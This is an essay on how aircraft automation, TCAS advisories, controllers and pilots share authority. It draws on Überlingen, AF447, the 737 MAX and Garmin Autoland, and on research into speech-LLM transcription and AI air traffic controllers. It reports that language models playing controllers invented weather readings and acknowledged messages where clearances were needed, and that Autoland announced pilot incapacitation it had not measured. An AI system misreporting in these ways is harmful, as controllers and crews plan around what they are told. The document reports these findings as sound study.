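Japanese investigators asked ICAO in July 2002 to make clear that TCAS advisories always take precedence over controllers' instructions. The Überlingen collision happened the same month, and in October the BFU made a similar request. In November 2003, nearly three years after the incident in Japan, ICAO adopted this rule, with an exception for manoeuvres that would endanger the aircraft. It also forbade pilots to manoeuvre in the opposite direction to an advisory. Once a crew reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's flight path until the crew reports returning to its clearance.

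This leaves a delay between the advisory and the crew's report of it. At Überlingen, the Boeing's crew took 23 seconds to report theirs, partly because the controller and the Tupolev's crew were using the frequency. The BFU recommended that aircraft transmit advisories to controllers automatically. Some countries have introduced this, but ICAO has no provisions on how controllers should use the information.

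A near-collision over Fribourg, Switzerland, in 2011 showed that pilots could still make the mistake of obeying a controller over TCAS. TCAS advised an Airbus A319 to descend and a small business jet to climb, and both crews complied. Nine seconds later a controller told the business jet to descend, and its crew obeyed. The aircraft came within about 100 feet of each other. When the business jet was below the Airbus, TCAS reversed both advisories.

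### How the logic copes with a pilot who disobeys

When two TCAS II systems coordinate their first advisories, both may select the same direction at the same moment. The system on the aircraft with the higher transponder address then switches to the opposite direction. TCAS II calculates its advisories assuming that the pilot will respond within about five seconds with a moderate pull or push.

If the predicted gap remains too small, TCAS first increases the required rate of climb or descent from 1,500 to 2,500 feet per minute. The two aircraft do not coordinate the timing of these stronger orders. At Überlingen, the Boeing received its order 14 seconds after the initial advisory and the Tupolev 28 seconds after. The Boeing's pilot obeyed, which reduced the vertical gap to the Tupolev, which was also descending.

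The remaining option is a reversal, which tells the climbing aircraft to descend and the descending aircraft to climb. In version 7 of TCAS II, which both aircraft carried, a reversal required that:

- the new direction would give a larger gap at the closest point than the old one, and more than 100 feet;
- the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction;
- at least 9 seconds had passed since the first advisory;
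- at least 4 seconds remained before the predicted collision.

The designers restricted reversals to prevent frequent changes of direction, which would have made pilots distrust the system. However, the Boeing and the Tupolev descended at almost the same rate and stayed within 100 feet of each other in altitude, so the conditions for a reversal were never met. A later version, 7.1, can reverse an advisory when two aircraft climb or descend together in this way.

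ACAS X, a newer family of collision avoidance systems developed for the FAA at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, approaches the problem differently. Instead of writing a rule for each situation, its designers wrote a model of how encounters develop and assigned costs to the outcomes. A collision has a very high cost, while an unnecessary alert or a reversal has a small one. A computer then works out in advance the expected cost Q of each action a in each state s, where a state includes the altitude difference, the vertical speeds and the time to closest approach:

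Q(s, a) = cost(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min Q(s′, a′)

The sum covers every state s′ that could follow one second later, weighted by its probability P. The "min" means that the system then chooses the action a′ with the lowest cost from that state. The probabilities account for whether and how soon the pilot responds. In flight, the system looks up the costs in the finished table.

Its sensors do not give the exact state, so it averages the costs over the states that fit the measurements. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the other aircraft is above with a probability of 60% and below with a probability of 40%:

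| Action | Cost if the other aircraft is above | Cost if it is below | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advise a climb | 60 | 5 | 38 |
| Advise a descent | 5 | 60 | 27 |
| Wait one second | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Waiting has the lowest average penalty, so the system issues no advisory yet. If the probability that the other aircraft is above rises to 90% after the next measurement, the average penalty for descending falls to 10.5 and the system advises a descent.

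A pilot who descends after an order to climb puts the aircraft in a different state, where a reversal may score best in the system's table. The system can therefore respond to disobedience without a special rule, but how well it responds depends on its model of the pilot. Suppose the model gives a pilot who has not yet responded a one-in-six chance of starting to respond in each second. The probability of no response after 28 seconds is then (5/6)²⁸, or about 0.6%. The actual probability is far higher if a controller has just told the pilot to do the opposite. If the model leaves out the controller, the system will overestimate the chance that the pilot will comply.

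ACAS X is not a learned system in the usual sense, because nobody trained it on examples of correct advisories, although its designers used recorded radar data to build models of encounters. Nor did anyone write its advisories as rules. (Neural networks that approximate such tables are learned systems, and training can introduce errors that the table does not have.)

### Should the machine's order always prevail?

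The first argument for the precedence rule is that TCAS has more current information than the controller. TCAS updates every second, while the Zurich controller's display could be 12 seconds old. He also had no way of knowing what TCAS had advised. A controller may know more about the planned routes, but in the last half-minute the aircraft's current altitudes and vertical speeds matter more. TCAS has this advantage as long as the aircraft report their altitudes correctly.

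If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. If both crews had followed TCAS, the planes would have moved apart. They collided because only one crew did. An advisory is safe to follow only if the other crew doesn't go against its own, so a rule for everyone is better than leaving the choice to each captain.

The Tupolev's crew had 36 seconds after the resolution advisory to weigh the two orders. That seems long enough for a short discussion, and the copilot did raise the right objection. But the instructor could not see the Boeing's advisory or judge its height by eye, so more discussion would have given him little new evidence. Knowing how TCAS coordinates its advisories would have helped him more, and he needed to learn that before the flight.

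These premises justify putting an advisory above a controller's instruction, but they don't justify always following the advisory, because near high ground the terrain can be a more urgent danger than the collision. TCAS II measures the height above the ground directly below but has no map of the terrain ahead. The Tupolev's manual therefore gave ground proximity warnings priority over TCAS. ICAO's exception for manoeuvres that would endanger the aircraft allows for the same problem.

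At low altitude TCAS has no order that could prevail. The Tupolev's manual listed these limits:

| Height above ground | Restriction |
| --- | --- |
| Below 1,450 ft | No advisory to increase a descent |
| Below 900 ft in a descent, or 1,100 ft in a climb | No resolution advisories |
| Below 400 ft in a descent, or 600 ft in a climb | No spoken alerts |

On 29 January 2025 a regional jet approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington collided with an Army helicopter at about 300 feet, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the jet's crew had received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision, but the jet was too low for a resolution advisory. Designers suppress resolution advisories at such heights because a descent could fly the aircraft into the ground and because aircraft near airports often pass close to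 each other safely. The rule that resolution advisories take precedence over controllers' instructions therefore could not have helped. The NTSB mainly criticized the FAA for placing a helicopter route too close to the approach path and air traffic control for relying too heavily on pilots to see and avoid each other.

Faulty altitude data cause a different problem, because TCAS can then order a manoeuvre in the wrong direction. If another aircraft is 300 feet below but its transponder reports an altitude 500 feet too high, TCAS places it 200 feet above and advises a descent towards it. The crew usually cannot detect the error. A transponder that is off can be just as dangerous. In 2006 a business jet collided with an airliner over Brazil after the jet's crew inadvertently switched off its transponder, which disabled the jet's TCAS and prevented the airliner's TCAS from detecting the jet.

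The defensible rule is that a resolution advisory takes priority over a controller's instruction, but not over a terrain or stall warning. Some advisories will be wrong because of bad data, but crews would probably do worse if they tried to guess which ones.

Even crews that accept the rule don't always fly the manoeuvre accurately. EUROCONTROL found in 2017 that pilots followed resolution advisories inaccurately in about a quarter of cases. Airbus offers an autopilot that flies the manoeuvre itself. This removes hesitation, but the autopilot would also follow an advisory based on a false altitude.

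### Learned systems that transcribe instructions

Most programmed aircraft systems do not process spoken orders. Garmin's Autoland can land a small aircraft after its pilot collapses, and it broadcasts what it is going to do, but it does not act on a controller's reply. Learned systems can process speech, and researchers hope to use them to catch misunderstandings between pilots and controllers.

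In *Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs*, Chung (2026) adapted a general model that combines speech recognition with a language model, training it mainly on recordings of real radio traffic in Czech-accented English. Its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number actually spoken, was 16.7%. The Zurich controller's order to expedite descent to flight level 350 because of crossing traffic had about 11 words, so a transcript with this error rate would contain nearly two errors on average.

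On simulated recordings of controllers, the same kind of model had an error rate of 1.18%. The gap shows why clean recordings are a poor basis for judging such a system. Another system, in *ATCCaps* (2026), had error rates of 14.9% on one set of radio calls and 20.0% on another. Many of the remaining errors involved long call signs and place names, which often identify the aircraft or its route.

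The error rate counts every word equally, although mistaking "descend" for "ascend" matters far more than losing a "good evening". *AIRHILT* (2025), which describes an environment for testing conflict warnings with human participants, adds that the error rate doesn't show how a transcription error would affect a pilot or controller during a critical event. The events where such a system would help most are also rare, so ordinary recordings contain few of them.

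Chung therefore also tested whether the model could pick out the important parts of a message. It extracted every call sign, command and value correctly in only 21 of 56 transcripts held back from training. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of extracted items that were right with the share of real items the model found. A perfect score is 1.

| Item | Training transcripts | Held-back transcripts |
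| --- | --- | --- |
| Call sign | 0.997 | 0.955 |
| Command | 0.976 | 0.667 |
| Value, such as an altitude | 0.990 | 0.674 |

Chung attributes most of the drop to inconsistent labels. In one case the model lost credit for extracting "one four knots" when the label was "at one four knots". Such penalties are unfair, but they can't explain the whole drop unless the training labels were much more consistent. The near-perfect training scores suggest that the model had partly memorised those transcripts.

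The intended use is to check readbacks, in which a pilot repeats an instruction so the controller can catch mistakes. Chung demonstrated this in case studies, which do not include a detection rate. He cites an earlier comparison in which people judged readbacks correctly 95.6% of the time and an automated system did so 59.9% of the time. In another study he cites, automated methods detected more than 80% of errors.

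Even a system that catches 80% of readback errors could be hard to use, because most readbacks are correct. Suppose one in 100 contains an error and the system wrongly flags 5% of the correct ones. In 10,000 readbacks, it would catch 80 of the 100 errors and raise 495 false alarms. About six in seven alarms would be false, and a busy controller might start to ignore the alarms.

A perfect readback checker would not have prevented the Überlingen collision. The Tupolev's crew correctly read back the second order to descend. That order conflicted with an advisory that appeared only in the cockpit, so the radio exchange looked normal.

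A system that transcribed every call might have detected the Boeing crew's report of a "TCAS descent" 13 seconds before the collision. The call would have been hard to transcribe, though, because both pilots started to speak at once, which made the beginning unintelligible, and they used the call sign of another flight that they often flew. *ATCCaps* also tested a model that matches recordings to call signs. It was right 89% of the time on recordings from its own collection and 77% on another. These figures do not show how it would handle a pilot who gives the wrong call sign, or a supervisor who calls a flight that does not exist.

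### Automated controllers

For an AI system, giving air traffic instructions is harder than transcribing them. Project Bluebird, a partnership between the British air traffic company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, is developing automated controllers in a simulation of British airspace. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes how two of them took an adapted version of the exam that NATS gives new trainees. Each managed traffic in three half-hour simulations while an instructor watched, and an assessor then graded the results.

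Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, and Falcon uses an optimisation program to search for efficient flight paths, so neither is a learned system. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) mentions that the project has also developed agents with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The 2025 trials did not assess these agents.

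| Skill | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

The safety grades reflect a strict standard taught by NATS, that aircraft should stay apart even if the controller gives no further instruction. If two flights are due to cross, for example, a controller might first clear the lower one to climb only to 1,000 feet below the other, so that the plan remains safe if the radio fails or a pilot responds late. Falcon never let two aircraft come too close, and the assessor noted that Hawk also maintained separation. But Hawk failed to ensure separation by the NATS standard six times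 and gave one unsafe instruction, and a count of actual conflicts would have missed all seven errors.

The trials did not test misheard instructions, because the programs sent instructions directly to the simulated aircraft and Carvell and colleagues left radio communication out of the assessment. Project Bluebird plans to move on to a live shadow trial of a real sector, according to *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026). In a shadow trial, a system normally works with live data while people control the traffic.

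Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, tested communication instead. They transcribed the conversation between pilot and controller during a small Cessna's sightseeing flight around San Francisco Bay, then had nine language models play the controller and answer the pilot's real messages one by one. They varied the instructions to the model, whether it saw an example from another flight, and whether the conversation history contained its own earlier answers or the real controller's. They ran 540 conversations of 36 exchanges each.

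Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 5, using only the 25 from each set-up that most resembled the real controller's. Even in this favourable selection, the models averaged about 4.1 for handling call signs and 2.1 for operational correctness. The best model overall scored 2.86 for correctness. A human expert who rescored 180 answers was about a point more generous but also ranked correctness lowest. (The expert could see the first scores, which may have influenced the new ones.)

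An answer in perfect radio language can therefore be wrong, and a listener may trust it more because it sounds right. Newer, stronger models might score higher, but the models in this test had no radar picture or current weather, and a better model would still need that information to know where the other aircraft were.

Some models also made their own mistakes worse. Under the longest and strictest instructions, they began to answer "Roger" when the pilot needed a clearance. Each of these answers entered the conversation history and made the next one more likely. In one case, a model missed a required handover to another airport's controllers. When the researchers replaced its earlier answers with the real controller's, it handled the same message correctly. But when the history included a real controller's wind and pressure readings, models more often invented readings of their own.

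The pilot's messages came from a fixed script, so the pilot could not question a wrong instruction or report a TCAS advisory. Ghazanfari and colleagues acknowledge that this probably understates the consequences of early errors. They conclude that current language models should be kept out of the control loop, though they could draft routine messages or help with training.

None of these experiments tested contradictory orders. The closest evidence comes from outside aviation. *ConInstruct* (2025) gave six language models written instructions with conflicting requirements and classified 3,600 responses. The proprietary models were good at detecting the conflicts. The study gives its highest rating to responses that point out the conflict and leave the decision to the user.

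Asking for clarification is appropriate for an office assistant, but after a resolution advisory there is no time to ask, and ICAO's rule already settles which instruction takes priority. If a pilot reports "TCAS climb" after an order to descend, an automated controller should acknowledge the report and stop giving that aircraft instructions to manoeuvre. Researchers could test this by replaying the Überlingen radio traffic, including the garbled report and the wrong call sign.

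## When pilots are confused, startled or incapacitated

Under ICAO's rule, a resolution advisory takes priority over a controller's instruction, but the rule helps only if the pilot is fit to follow the advisory. Pilots sometimes misread what the automation is doing, overreact to an alarm, believe a false display or pass out. An automated system should respond differently to each of these problems, but it can detect only what pilots do, and the same behaviour can have several causes.

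### Four problems that can look alike

Mode confusion occurs when a pilot misunderstands what the automation is doing, such as believing it is holding an altitude when it is holding a rate of climb. Startle is a brief, involuntary reaction to a sudden event such as a loud alarm. Surprise comes from an event that contradicts what the pilot expected, and it can last longer than startle. Over-trust means relying on automation more than its accuracy in the situation justifies. Incapacitation means that a pilot is completely unable to do the job, as after a heart attack, or partly unable, as with drowsiness or lack of oxygen.

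| Problem | What a machine could record | Why the sign can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mode confusion | Inputs that work against the active mode | The pilot may be overriding the mode on purpose |
| Startle | Large, abrupt inputs just after an alarm | Turbulence can also call for large inputs |
| Over-trust | No reaction to a false indication | The machine would have to know that the indication is false |
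| Incapacitation | No inputs, closed eyes, no answer to a prompt | An alert pilot may touch nothing for long periods in cruise |

None of these signs shows what the pilot believes. Over-trust in a false display is especially hard to detect, because the system would first have to detect that the display was false, and if it could do that, it could remove the display.

### Air France 447

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Its automation was programmed rather than machine-learned. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, recovered the flight recorders from the seabed two years later. According to the BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the captain had just left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots were flying through cloud at 35,000 feet at night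 when ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes.

Pitot probes are small tubes that face the oncoming air. Computers compare the pressure inside them with that of the surrounding air, and the difference grows roughly with the square of the speed. If ice blocks a probe and the pressure in it drops, the indicated speed drops too. The speed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60, which corresponds to about a twentieth of the correct pressure difference. The A330 has three probes so that its computers can reject a single bad reading, but the same ice can block all three, just as the same software fault can affect two channels that run the same code.

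| Time (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2:10:05 | Autopilot disconnects, then the automatic thrust control; the copilot in the right seat takes over |
| 2:10:16 | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 2:10:36 | Left speed display is correct again, at 223 knots |
| 2:10:51 | Continuous stall warning begins; the flying copilot applies full thrust and pulls the nose up |
| About 2:11:06 | All three speed displays agree, at 185 knots |
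| 2:11:42 | Captain returns; within seconds the stall warning stops |
| About 2:12:17 | Flying copilot pushes the nose down; the stall warning soon starts again |
| 2:14:28 | Aircraft hits the sea |

In normal operation, the A330's computers limit the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle becomes too steep, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. When the speed readings disagreed, the computers switched to alternate law, a set of control rules without this protection. The aircraft also became harder to control in roll. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that the system was reacting as designed.

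The copilots therefore took over an aircraft that handled differently from what they were used to, in turbulence and close to the highest altitude it could sustain. It rolled 8 degrees to the right within two seconds. The flying copilot moved his sidestick left and right, almost to its limits, and also pulled back, raising the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute.

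Such a climb uses up speed. If thrust and drag cancel out, an aircraft that gains height h slows from v₀ to v according to:

v² = v₀² − 2gh

Climbing 3,000 feet (914 metres) would alone slow an aircraft flying at about 240 metres per second by about 41 metres per second, or a sixth. The displayed speed fell by a third because drag also slowed the aircraft and thinner air lowered the reading. The engines were producing less thrust than level flight required because the automatic system had reduced thrust shortly before disconnecting.

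The BEA attributes the size of the copilot's first inputs to startle and to a lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude. It had more difficulty explaining why he kept pulling back. He may have been concentrating on the roll, carrying out a climb he had wanted to make earlier, or afraid of flying too fast. The BEA had about 1,300 parameters from the flight data recorder and two hours of sound from the voice recorder, but it could not determine what he was aiming for in pitch. A computer on board would have had no better evidence and only seconds to interpret it.

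The crew also showed signs of mode confusion and over-trust. The other copilot read out the change to alternate law, but the flying copilot may not have grasped it and may still have believed that the aircraft could not stall. The flight director, a pair of bars that shows pilots how to steer, had been guiding the crew to hold their altitude. It vanished, then reappeared in a different mode, with the bars now indicating a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. The BEA thinks the bars probably influenced the flying copilot. The procedure for unreliable airspeed includes switching them off, but neither copilot called for that procedure.

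The crew had little help recognising the problem. The computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, but they displayed consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, without a message that the airspeed was unreliable. They showed a maximum speed but no minimum. A separate altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the disconnection and the continuous stall warning, which may have kept the crew from recognising the stall warning.

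The stall warning then became misleading. Once the aircraft was falling with an angle of attack above 40 degrees, the measured speeds were so low that the computers rejected the data, and the warning stopped. When the copilot finally, and correctly, lowered the nose, the data became valid and the warning resumed. The captain, who had missed the beginning of the emergency, heard the warning start and stop.

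The autopilot disconnected because it lacked reliable data, and the pilots needed the same data to understand why. In other cases of false airspeed in cruise that the BEA studied, almost all the crews who heard a stall warning considered it irrelevant, so blaming an unusually weak crew would be too simple. But those crews survived, which means the sudden handover does not explain the whole accident either.

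### The response that Boeing assumed

In the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the pilots had to stop a programmed function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that was acting on false data. Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. With the flaps retracted and the autopilot off, MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail to lower the nose when the measured angle of attack was too high. A high reading from one of the two sensors was enough to activate it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the high reading persisted, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

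On Lion Air flight 610, on 29 October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew countered each push, though only partly for the last few. The crash killed 189 people. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, on 10 March 2019, the sensors differed by 59 degrees, and 157 people died.

Boeing classified MCAS activating when it shouldn't as a major failure condition, two grades below catastrophic, according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the stabiliser's movement, trim the aircraft back immediately and, if the movement continued, follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off the electric trim. FAA guidance allowed such assumptions.

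Boeing also tested the failure with pilots in a simulator, but the test reproduced only the tail's movement, not the false sensor reading that would cause it. In the real failure, the same reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and produced alerts that the airspeeds and altitudes disagreed. The pilots in the simulator therefore had one fault to diagnose, while the accident crews had several symptoms that seemed to call for different checklists.

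The assumption mattered because a major condition may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours. If a late or wrong response turns it into a crash, crews could fail to respond correctly only once in 10,000 occurrences before the crash rate exceeded the catastrophic target:

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

If one crew in ten failed, the rate would be 10⁻⁶, a thousand times too high. Boeing did not have to make this calculation. No practical number of simulator sessions could have confirmed a crew failure rate of one in 10,000.

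A different Lion Air crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft on its previous flight. They noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down and switched off the electric trim. They switched it back on, saw the problem return, then switched it off for the rest of the flight and landed safely. So a crew could respond correctly, but not immediately, and there was no certainty that they would. The Ethiopian crew apparently switched off the electric trim too, but the aircraft was still badly out of trim when they did. Later data suggest that the electric trim was on again shortly before MCAS made its last nose-down input.

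The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. It asked the FAA to require Boeing to reassess the MAX, taking into account every alert that could accompany a failure, and to change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as assumed. It asked for the same to be done for other American airliners, and for the FAA to notify foreign regulators. It also called for validated methods of testing assumptions about pilots, and rules requiring their use. The last two recommendations asked the FAA to set design standards for diagnostic tools that would show crews which action to take first, and then to require those tools on aircraft.

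The NTSB compared the confusing alerts with those on Air France 447. A joint FAA and industry study had reported in 2002 that no method existed for estimating how likely human error was with a particular design. The NTSB stressed that it did not analyse the accident pilots' actions in its recommendations, which was a task for the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators.

### Garmin Autoland's first emergency

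Garmin's Autoland, first certified in 2020, is meant for light aircraft and small business aircraft whose pilot can no longer fly. By October 2026, it was installed in more than 2,500 aircraft, and manufacturers offered it on more than 15 models (Walsh, 2026, *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*). The FAA and EASA approved it for another turboprop, the PC-12 PRO, in September 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*).

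The system works in these steps:

1. A pilot or passenger presses a button, or the system engages on its own after a long period without pilot input or a loss of cabin pressure.
2. It selects a suitable airport and flies there.
3. It broadcasts its intentions on the emergency frequency and the airport's local frequency.
4. It lowers the flaps and landing gear, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines.

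A pilot can cancel the system at any time by pressing the autopilot disconnect button, and then has to fly the aircraft. The system is almost certainly programmed rather than learned, because published accounts describe set triggers and standard messages without mentioning machine learning, and it predates EASA's first guidance on approving machine-learning systems.

AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* describes the first emergency use of Autoland, on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers had left Aspen, Colorado, and was climbing through 23,000 feet when it rapidly lost cabin pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks. Autoland engaged automatically, chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and announced "pilot incapacitation" and an emergency landing in 19 minutes.

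Both pilots were conscious. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said they chose to leave the system on because they were in cloud and icing over mountains and did not know why the pressure had failed. They were ready to take over if it malfunctioned. The operator called the system "all-or-nothing", so the pilots apparently could not correct the message without giving up the automatic landing. Another pilot heard someone in an oxygen mask report the pressure loss on the emergency frequency, but the tower treated the King Air as an aircraft without a working radio. It cleared the King Air to land on any runway and held other traffic.

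The aircraft landed safely. According to AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes*, the FAA said that the pilot had lost communication with controllers and that the agency was investigating. Ryan, in *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*, reported that the operator had corrected early stories that the pilots had been unable to fly. In a comment on that article, a reader objected that the aircraft had stayed at 18,000 feet over high ground for ten minutes, although lower terrain lay to the west. This is one commenter's reconstruction, but it points to a real drawback of letting a system choose the route when people on board could choose a better one.

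This was still the only recorded emergency activation when Daleo (2026) wrote *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*. One success in one attempt is weak evidence of reliability, since even a system that worked only 5% of the time would succeed on its first attempt one time in twenty. The tests Garmin performed for certification are stronger evidence.

### When the system misjudges the pilots

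Autoland detected low cabin pressure and announced that the pilots were incapacitated, which it had not measured. Taking control was still reasonable. Suppose p is the probability that nobody on board can fly, L is the cost of leaving an aircraft without a pilot, and c is the cost of taking over from pilots who are fine. Taking over has the lower expected cost when:

p × L > (1 − p) × c

If L is a thousand times c, the system should take over whenever p exceeds about 0.1%. The real values of L and c are uncertain, but an unnecessary landing that the pilots can cancel is clearly much less harmful than a crash.

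Waiting for proof that the pilots are incapacitated could also take too long. After a rapid loss of pressure at 35,000 feet, people can typically act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds, although they have longer at 23,000 feet. A pressure sensor can trigger the system before anyone passes out.

This reasoning justifies taking control but not announcing a diagnosis. Controllers and firefighters plan around what they hear and would prepare differently for a conscious crew. A more accurate message would report an automatic landing after a loss of cabin pressure, with the condition of the pilots unknown. Conscious pilots could then press a button that updates the message to say someone has responded.

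That button shouldn't also cancel the landing. People who lack oxygen often feel fine while their judgement is failing, so a pilot who can press a button may still be unfit to fly. Taking back control should remain a separate action, but it should be easy because the system may have chosen a bad route. Designers cannot fully protect against both a false alarm and an overconfident pilot. In the King Air, the pilots could take over at any time, so the false announcement caused confusion but left them in command.

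The Air France autopilot made, in effect, the opposite error by handing over to pilots who were not ready. It could not carry on, because it depended on airspeed data it could no longer rely on, but its designers could have made the system show the crew more clearly why they had to take over. A later section covers what a system should fall back on in such cases.

### Flying with one pilot at the controls

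Detecting incapacitation would matter much more if airliners flew with one pilot at the controls. Manufacturers have proposed this for the cruise phase of long flights, while the other pilot sleeps. Researchers at the Dutch and German aerospace centres studied the idea for EASA, and their *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) concluded that this arrangement could not currently be shown to be as safe as flying with two pilots in the cockpit.

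A second pilot detects incapacitation fairly well, but not instantly. Rutten and colleagues cite a 1971 simulator study in which crew members took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes, and 90 seconds on average, to notice subtle incapacitation. The sensors that Rutten and colleagues reviewed were slower and less accurate. A second pilot can notice sweating or an odd remark and ask a question, whereas no single instrument covers every form of incapacitation.

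| Method | Main weakness |
| --- | --- |
| Heart or brain sensors | Pilots are unlikely to accept wearing them |
| Eye-tracking cameras | Sunglasses and changing light may disturb them |
| Checking inputs for illogical commands | Long periods of cruise need no commands |
| A prompt that the pilot must answer | It can interrupt other work and raise false alarms |
| Visits by cabin crew every 15 minutes | They can miss subtle signs, and cargo flights have no cabin crew |

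If a pilot became incapacitated at a random moment between visits, cabin crew would take 7.5 minutes on average to find out, five times as long as the second pilot took in the 1971 study. A camera system that estimates drowsiness would probably use machine learning, so sunglasses unlike any in its training data could cause a distribution shift.

False alarms are another difficulty. Rutten and colleagues put the probability of sudden, complete incapacitation among pilots aged 55 to 65 at about one in a million, presumably per flight hour. A monitor that gave one false alarm per thousand hours would wake the resting pilot a thousand times for nothing for every real case of this kind. A larger share of its drowsiness alarms would be correct, because drowsiness is far more common. In the project's A320 simulator trial, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was alone, and several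 pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

Waking the other pilot doesn't restore a full crew immediately. Sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can last up to 35 minutes. The A320 trial found no effect of sleep inertia on how crews handled an engine fire, but few crews took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started.

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) tested decision-making rather than sleep. In September 2024, nine crews each flew two scenarios in an A350 simulator, one with a passenger whose illness got worse and one with a double hydraulic failure. The captain rested outside the simulator while a first officer flew alone. After a call for help, the captain returned within about two minutes but was supposed to stay out of decisions until 15 minutes after the call, to represent sleep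 inertia.

In eight of the 18 runs, the first officer diverted to another airport without waiting for the captain to return to duty. In four of these runs, the crew later chose a different airport. Other first officers waited, and one kept flying towards Iceland with a double hydraulic failure, away from closer airports in Britain. One accidentally switched off the autopilot just after the first failure and noticed only because of a second alert. Most captains did not wait the full 15 minutes.

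The researchers acknowledge that nine crews are too few to estimate how often such errors would occur. The pilots also knew that something would go wrong. The trial does show that with both the captain and first officer on duty, the second pilot not only detects incapacitation but also provides a check on each decision. The study found no technical or procedural replacement for this check.

Several pilots suggested software that recommends a diversion airport. This could help, but a lone pilot might start accepting its advice without checking it. Suppose that in 1,000 decisions an unaided pilot makes 50 mistakes, including 3 in the 10 most unusual cases, while the software is wrong only in those 10. A pilot who always follows the software makes 10 mistakes instead of 50, but gets all 10 unusual cases wrong instead of 3. Researchers who looked only at the average error rate would consider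 this a success. They therefore need to measure separately how often pilots reject wrong advice and how often pilots reject right advice.

Even a programmed calculator can mislead pilots in this way. In the hydraulic scenario, three crews calculated their landing distance without counting on reverse thrust, which still worked. The result, more than 3,400 metres, ruled out all the nearby airports, so they flew to London, which added about an hour. The researchers could not tell whether the crews had left out reverse thrust by mistake or deliberately, for extra margin.

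EASA limited its conclusion to current cockpit designs. The failure to demonstrate equal safety in those designs does not prove that a future cockpit couldn't achieve it. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reported that the agency wanted more research and new technology before going further. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, said the idea had stalled for now, according to FLYER. Pilots and manufacturers both have an economic interest in the outcome.

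### Does a human in the loop make edge cases safe?

The usual argument for keeping a human in the loop is that nobody can list every edge case in advance. Automation carries on in a case its designers missed, but a person can notice that something makes no sense, ask a colleague and try something else. According to this argument, automation that a pilot can overrule only has to be safe in the conditions its designers foresaw.

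There is good evidence that pilots can handle unexpected situations. The crew of the Lion Air flight before the accident stopped MCAS without training for it, and the Japan Airlines captain in 2001 avoided a collision by looking out of the window. Accident records also understate what pilots contribute, because flights on which the crew corrected a fault are rarely investigated.

One objection is that the pilot may not have enough time. A human backup works only if:

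time to notice + time to diagnose + time to act < time available

On Air France 447, the continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. Better training would probably shorten the first two terms, as defenders of the argument reply, and the BEA thought that a better grasp of high-altitude flight could have helped this crew considerably. But the BEA also observed that false airspeed can appear in too many ways for pilots to train for all of them. Training works best for failures that instructors already know about, and the argument depends on pilots handling the rest.

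Pilots are also less independent of the automation than assumed. On Air France 447, the same blocked probes misled the computers and the crew. On the 737 MAX, the false sensor reading that activated MCAS also made the control column shake. Pilots can look for other evidence, and the Lion Air first officer asked a controller for the aircraft's altitude. But a controller's display normally shows the altitude the aircraft transmits, so this check might have repeated the error. The speed on the radar display was better evidence because radar measures an aircraft's movement over the ground.

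More reliable automation can make this worse. A pilot who almost never has to intervene gets little practice and may become bored or drowsy, as the lone pilots in the simulator did. Prompts and simulator sessions help, and a second pilot helps more. Still, removing the pilots would not necessarily make flying safer. In all three accidents, the automation failed first because of false sensor data, and nothing suggests that it would have recovered on its own.

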